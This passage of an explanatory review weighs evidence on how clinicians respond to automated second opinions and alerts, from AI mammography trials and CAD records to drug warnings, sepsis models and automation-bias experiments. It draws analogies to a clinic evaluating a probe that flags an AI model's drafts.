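By this measure MASAI's result is good but much less striking. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse than double reading. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit, so the trial met its aim. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.70. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers,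 which could easily be chance, so Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the women in the trial but may not hold more widely. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, but those numbers are small too.

The rise in sensitivity should be read with the same caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screening-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the comparison group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers.

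If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have become apparent within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. The next screening round would probably have caught many of the others, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Some may have been overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase detection of low-grade cancers confined to the ducts, for which overdiagnosis is the greatest worry. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

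A triage clinic could apply this test by following up with patients whose messages the probe did not flag and counting how many needed emergency care in the next few days. Counting only correct flags would credit the probe for finding hazards that patients or nurses would have dealt with anyway.

### Trials from late 2026

A flag may be more useful if it leads to a different kind of test instead of another look at the same image. An MRI scan, for example, can reveal a cancer that is invisible on a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI picked out women who had normal mammograms but a high estimated risk of cancer. Among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI scan than in those who did not. This comparison shows the value of MRI for the women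 the AI flagged, but not how well the AI chose them.

England has begun a much larger trial of AI as a reader, called EDITH. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether software can replace the second human reader. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a separate National Health Service evaluation that also tried Google's software as the arbiter when two human readers disagreed.

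### A warning that doctors could barely get past

In MASAI, radiologists made the decision even on the strongest flags, and they recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a more forceful design in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, which make bleeding much more likely when taken together.

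Penn Medicine describes the design as a "nearly hard stop". When a doctor tried to order both drugs for a patient, the software blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed them together. The doctor had to phone the pharmacy to do this, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Hospitals kept their existing procedure for the comparison group, in which a pharmacist intervened. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders set off 342 alerts.

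Doctors gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts in the stop group, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of them came to harm. The same board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

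The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem. An alert counted as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the abandoned combination was dangerous or one the patient needed. A monitor that blocks a model's answers can likewise look more successful than it is if its operator counts only the answers it blocks.

The stop group had 194 alerts, so the stop led doctors to drop about 85 more orders than the existing procedure would have. This might justify the four known delays, but only if enough of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, and the trial counted orders without measuring bleeding. Doctors also went ahead after more than four in ten stops, despite the inconvenience, which suggests that they often believed the patient needed both drugs.

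*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only alerts that interrupt the doctor have support from randomised trials. The evidence is weaker for passive alerts, which appear without interrupting. All the studies of them had positive results, but none were randomised.

The triage clinic's equivalent of a nearly hard stop would be to hold every flagged draft until a nurse releases it. With the probe from the earlier worked example, 47 of every 101 held drafts would answer harmless messages. The delay could also hurt patients who describe real hazards, since someone with internal bleeding would hear nothing while the draft waited for review. Sending the fixed notice to phone the clinic as soon as the probe flags a message would reduce that risk. The nurse would also need a quick way to release a good answer, which the Pennsylvania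 design deliberately did not include for its doctors.

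## Records of computer prompts and alerts in routine care

Records of routine care cover far more patients than any trial, and they show how staff respond to prompts over months and years. But they are harder to interpret, because prompts were not randomly assigned to patients' cases.

### Computer-aided detection in US clinics

US regulators approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

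Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 centres in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that period, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with or without CAD. Both studies counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it within about a year of a normal reading.

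| | Fenton: seven centres before CAD | Fenton: same centres after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
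| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

After adopting CAD, the seven centres recalled about 30% more women and did 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose, but this could easily be chance, since only 156 of the cancers were in women screened with CAD. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer, which seems to depend on the gain in sensitivity being real. The raw numbers of recalls and cancers found give about 600 recalls per additional cancer.

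A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms found less harm. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted CAD, and that sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues found no improvement with CAD on any measure, even when they left out each radiologist's first year using it. The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. But they read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to roughly 15 cancers. Many of these radiologists used CAD at one workplace and not at another, so the patients screened with CAD may also have differed from those screened without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

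The evidence is mixed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that CAD was the realistic alternative to a second human reader, which most US practices could not afford. Lehman and colleagues list this study among those that relied on historical comparisons, which can't separate the software's effect from other changes over time.

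### Why the early promise did not last

CAD had looked promising in tests where radiologists read a selected set of films. In one, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. With CAD, they spotted the cancer in 42% of readings of women who had it, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. That is about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer spotted, which seems a fair trade-off within the test.

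But about a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. At the screening rate, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce about 140 additional false recalls for each additional cancer detected, close to the estimate by Fenton's team. The match is partly luck, since the test used unusually difficult cancers and readers probably recall more women in a test than in practice. Still, the early results and the disappointing records may conflict less than they seem to.

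The software made the problem worse by marking so many places. In the test, it marked an average of 2.8 places per case, and it marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic assumption, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer in every 1,000 women.

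CAD may also have worked mainly by making radiologists readier to recall women. Before CAD, the seven centres had a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 90.2%. The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence for cancer follows two equally wide bell curves, one for women who have cancer and one for women who don't. Under that assumption, a reader with the centres' earlier results who lowered the threshold for recall until specificity fell to 87.2% would reach a sensitivity of about 84.4%, without getting any better at telling the two groups apart. The centres with CAD reached 84.0%. This is a crude model of many different readers, but it suggests that asking the radiologists to recall more women might have done as much as the software.

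Recalls did not rise in the same way for the digital mammograms in Lehman's study, possibly because radiologists had learned to dismiss the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reading test with digital images in which the marks had no overall influence on radiologists' decisions, and another test in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when CAD had left them unmarked. If readers ignore most marks but are still somewhat reassured when there are none, CAD could lower sensitivity, as it appeared to do among the 107 radiologists.

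Differences between clinics complicate all these comparisons. In Fenton's study, the seven centres that bought the software already recalled fewer women before buying it than the centres that never bought it (10.1% versus 11.2%). Their patients were younger and their radiologists less experienced. Comparing the same centres before and after avoids this problem, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time. In Lehman's data, white women had 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age and several other differences, but they couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

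### A prompt that waits for the radiologist

A more recent system avoids some of these problems by issuing alerts rarely and late. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. At every site, two radiologists read each examination independently, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI for that examination. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

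The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal. It applied a feature called the safety net to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the images without any marks. If they judged one of these highly suspicious examinations unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. These are the results in the AI group.

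| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 |
| Warning shown, because the radiologist had found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted warning | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed after an accepted warning | 204 |

Radiologists saw a warning for fewer than nine in every 1,000 women, accepted almost half of the warnings, and found one cancer for about every 11 warnings. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. With the older CAD software, even the optimistic calculation gave one additional cancer for thousands of marks. The AI was probably much more accurate, but it also helped that the system used a strict threshold and showed no warning in 1,726 cases where it would only have repeated what the radiologist had already noticed.

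Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate their result when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Every examination had two readers, and in many cases only one of them used the AI, so the other might have found the cancer alone. Some of the cancers might also have been found at the next screening.

The comparison between groups depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations that the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the two groups contained different kinds of cases. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000). After adjustment for the pair of readers and the AI's tag, it was slightly lower (37.4 versus 38.3). Also after adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Several other adjustment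 methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, but random assignment would have been better. Radiologists found 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women after accepting a warning from the AI. This figure doesn't depend on the adjustment, and it could account for most of the difference in cancers found.

More than half of that difference came from cancers still confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis may explain part of it. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show what happened to the women behind the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected. Those decisions may have spared healthy women a recall or left cancers untreated. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

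The "normal" tag raises the opposite concern, that readers may relax when software finds nothing. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with this tag and 67 seconds on the others. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. The control group, which read without the AI viewer, found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference might reflect automation bias, but with only 45 cancers, chance is also a plausible explanation. The AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag, which doesn't fit the idea that its radiologists had stopped looking.

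A triage clinic could copy the safety net by having the nurse judge every message first and showing the probe's flag only if the nurse had called the message harmless. In the earlier example, the nurse alone caught 48 of 60 hazards and the probe flagged 54. If their misses are independent, the nurse would see at most 58 warnings per 1,000 messages, 11 of them for hazards the nurse had missed. The design saves no work, because the nurse still reads all 1,000 messages, but it prevents the nurse from using the lack of a flag as a reason to skip a message.

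### Drug warnings and reminders

Doctors who prescribe by computer see warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research which found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The paper's own study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 326,000 drug warnings and accepted fewer than 1% of them. They also received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and typically accepted about one in five.

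Ancker and colleagues studied why people stop responding to alerts. They may be overloaded, so that useful alerts get lost among useless ones, or they may get used to an alert and notice it less each time. The records fit overload better. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

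If getting more reminders causes clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept only 0.56 per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders per visit may have had more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload.

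Ancker and colleagues found little sign of people getting used to alerts. They followed six new reminders over time, and acceptance fell steadily for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. That decline probably reflects the season, since by late winter many patients have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle whether people get used to alerts. In an earlier experiment that the study cites, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

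How clinicians respond to an alert can also depend on who receives it. After adjustment for other differences, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning. Timing may also matter. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else. One of them wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, to avoid having to keep track of them.

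An override rate doesn't measure how many mistakes clinicians make. A doctor who renews a drug that a patient has taken safely for years may be right to dismiss the warning every time. Ancker and colleagues didn't know how serious each warning was, and nobody reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate. The study also counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked on it or opened the suggested set of orders, so a patient may have received proper care even when the reminder was ignored. A clinic that logs how often nurses dismiss a probe's flags would have the same problem, and would need physicians to review a sample of the dismissed messages to tell fatigue from good judgement.

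### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors that track heart rate, breathing and oxygen produce even more false alarms. Chris Bonafide and colleagues at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed patients' rooms to check what was happening when each alarm sounded. On ordinary wards, 99% of alarms needed no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015). Bonafide's study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, cites research in which more than 90% of alarms in children's intensive care and more than 70% in adult intensive care were irrelevant to the patient's safety.

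AHRQ's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses in a follow-up study took more than ten minutes on average to respond. Fewer than 1% of the alarms needed action, so the average mostly reflects how nurses treat false alarms. A nurse who can see that a child is only wriggling has no reason to hurry. The average doesn't measure how long a child in real danger would wait.

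In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in records from three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds at the two busier hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 100 additional alarms per hour would add less than a second to the response to a high-severity alarm and about 21 seconds to the response to a low-severity one. This suggests that staff can keep responding quickly to serious alarms if the system marks which ones are serious. However, a fast confirmation doesn't show that anyone helped the patient, since it may only mean that someone silenced the alarm.

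Newer devices have not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some hospitals, staff switched the alarms off or avoided using them.

### Sepsis alerts that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have a strong reason to want an automatic warning. Epic, a US medical-records software company, offers a model that repeatedly calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it.

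Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At the threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were correct. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

The test also measured how often the model caught sepsis that doctors had not treated in time, which studies of second signals often leave out. The model caught 843 cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have improved.

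Epic disputed the result. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The definition matters because a model can look accurate by picking up on what doctors already suspect. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to recognise the doctors' suspicion. A probe that reads activations from a finished draft could look accurate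 in a similar way, by detecting that the model has already written a warning to the patient.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the same model in two other emergency departments, both county-run, and found that random alerts would have had about the same specificity. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order tests and antibiotics, which could have changed the model's scores. Once staff start acting on a monitor's alerts, their records no longer show how it would perform if they didn't.

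The University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a surge in alerts can be disruptive even if they are accurate, because more patients are in danger and there aren't enough staff. The commentary reports that staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model's failures.

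Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. But results varied widely between hospitals, and the model still produced many alerts, most of them false.

Part of the reason is that the model scores each patient repeatedly over a stay of several days. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported the second version's results in two ways. Per hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff must handle every alert, so the per-prediction results are closer to their experience. An operator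 whose probe scores every message in a long conversation should also report results both ways.

### A sepsis alert linked to fewer deaths

The most encouraging record comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive care doctors. Its alerts prompt a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspected sepsis. A 2022 study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those whose confirmation took longer. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% with later confirmation.

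The study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts got a slow one. Because every patient had an alert, the comparison can't show how many would have died without TREWS, and it doesn't cover patients whose sepsis the system missed. Clinicians also weren't assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, an alert may wait for hours because the team is small or overwhelmed, and such a team may also give worse care in other ways (Freethink, *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*). The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, and they describe the result as an association.

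The commentary that criticised Epic's model credits TREWS with reducing deaths and suggests that its design, shaped by the people who would use it, was a major reason. That may be right, because asking for a decision on each alert, as PRAIM's safety net also did, makes the alert harder to ignore. But TREWS and Epic's model also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the design.

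Randomised trials would give a clearer answer, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of sepsis alerts based on machine learning, only three of which looked at what happened to treatment or patients. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to an alert or to usual care. Within an hour of arrival, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group had received antibiotics, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. By three hours the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that alerts save lives.

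### Reducing the number of alerts

Removing useless alerts is the obvious remedy, and Ancker and colleagues recommend starting with repeats for the same patient. It is harder to show that this improves responses to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts, but the rate could fall that much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they had accepted seven of every 100 alerts and the hospital had then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would have accepted seven of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%. The removal would still have saved them time. To find out whether the pharmacists had become more attentive, the hospital would need to compare their responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the removal.

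*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, discusses three further approaches. Hospitals can rank alerts by severity, so that only the most serious interrupt the doctor. They can also require a written reason for overriding a serious alert, or use software that learns from each doctor's past responses which alerts to hide. All three have proved feasible, but only in studies at single hospitals. In the Swedish alarm records, staff kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms, which gives some support to ranking by severity.

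Software that learns which alerts to hide is the riskiest of these for a safety monitor. If a doctor habitually dismisses an important warning, the software will learn to hide it, and the record will contain no further overrides to reveal the mistake. The same could happen if a triage clinic retrained its probe on the flags nurses had accepted. The clinic could reduce the risk by training only on physicians' labels and regularly sending a random sample of the hidden flags to a physician who doesn't know they were hidden.

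## Laboratory studies of how people respond to a second opinion

Hospital records rarely show what a radiologist would have decided without a prompt. In a laboratory, researchers can have people judge the same cases with and without help, and choose cases where the help is wrong. This lets them measure automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence the person could have used.

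### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 cases to read with CAD, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose cancers that the software handled badly. It marked the right place in only 10, marked only wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. The readers did much worse than expected, so the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without CAD.

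| Correct decisions | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy women | 90% | 86% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Without them, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

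The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the readers themselves. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women, which suggests that they wanted more evidence before any recall. Under the bell-curve model applied earlier to US clinics, a threshold strict enough to raise specificity from 86% to 90% would lower sensitivity from 68% to about 60%, which is half the actual drop. The same threshold would lower sensitivity for unmarked cancers from 46% to about 38%, but the readers with CAD recalled only 21% of them. The missing marks therefore seem to have reduced recalls by more than a stricter threshold would explain.

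Relying on the prompts had made sense in an earlier trial, where all 20 readers had used the software. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy women. The new set had 9 unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy women. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer were distracting. Likewise, a clinic can't count on its nurses to notice if a probe gets worse after a model update.

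The readers may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have seen an abnormality and dismissed it because it was unmarked. Telling them to search the whole image would help only if they had stopped too soon.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The earlier trial had found no significant effect of CAD on average. Its 50 readers had judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the software. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether the average concealed opposite effects. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's ability without CAD as

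sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

CAD raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had caught 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%, so the loss was larger than their 11-point advantage. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones.

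The finding about the most able readers is fragile. It comes from about 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers drew the line between the groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm, which makes the intervals look more precise than they are. People selected for doing well once also tend to do worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because ability was only weakly related to sensitivity. They also found no clear effect when they analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, so it's unclear whether wrong marks caused the loss. Still, an average effect near zero doesn't show that people ignored the tool, so a clinic testing a probe should look separately at the hazards that nurses find difficult.

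### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond to advice that is plainly wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

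| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they don't measure the harm done by wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong, even if following it is sensible overall. A wrong rating also doesn't always change a patient's care. In Dutch screening, for example, neither category 1 nor category 2 leads to a recall (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

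Experience also helped in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

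Experience seems to protect people less when the software misses something. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

With AI, the readers' specificity on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%, although false marks should have made it fall. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. The scores shown with the marks may also have reassured them, because the software displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of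 the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did so with it. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing the cases again.

On the cancers the AI had missed, eye-tracking showed readers' gaze settling 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. This drop is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may often have looked at the abnormality and dismissed it.

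### Why good advice may not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's estimates. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Along with the X-ray, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the averaged opinion of five specialists.

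The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To find out why the AI's estimates hadn't helped, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

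log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the AI's output when the disease is present, divided by its probability when the disease is absent. An ideal radiologist would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's output added to what they already knew. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The formula fitted best on the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

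Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output, taken alone, is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. If the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. If its output only reflects a faint shadow the radiologist has already considered, the chance should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 34% in both cases, which is far too low in the first and too high in the second. The second error is the same double counting that can occur when a nurse and a probe both respond to the words "black stools".

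This pattern could explain why average accuracy didn't change. The AI's estimates improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. This explanation is less certain than the average result because they had not registered this model before the experiment. The study also judged accuracy against the opinion of the five specialists, who could be wrong.

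The result is compatible with Dratsch's, because a radiologist can give advice too little weight overall and still make errors by following it in some cases.

### When to show the signal

If people judge a case before they see the signal, the lack of an alert can't make them stop searching early. PRAIM's safety net works this way. Gommers tested a milder delay. Nine radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, in three sessions at least 18 days apart. In one session they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's marks immediately, and in another they saw the marks only after clicking a button. The AI was wrong about 48 of the examinations.

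| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUROC where the AI was right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUROC where the AI was wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity where the AI was wrong | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |

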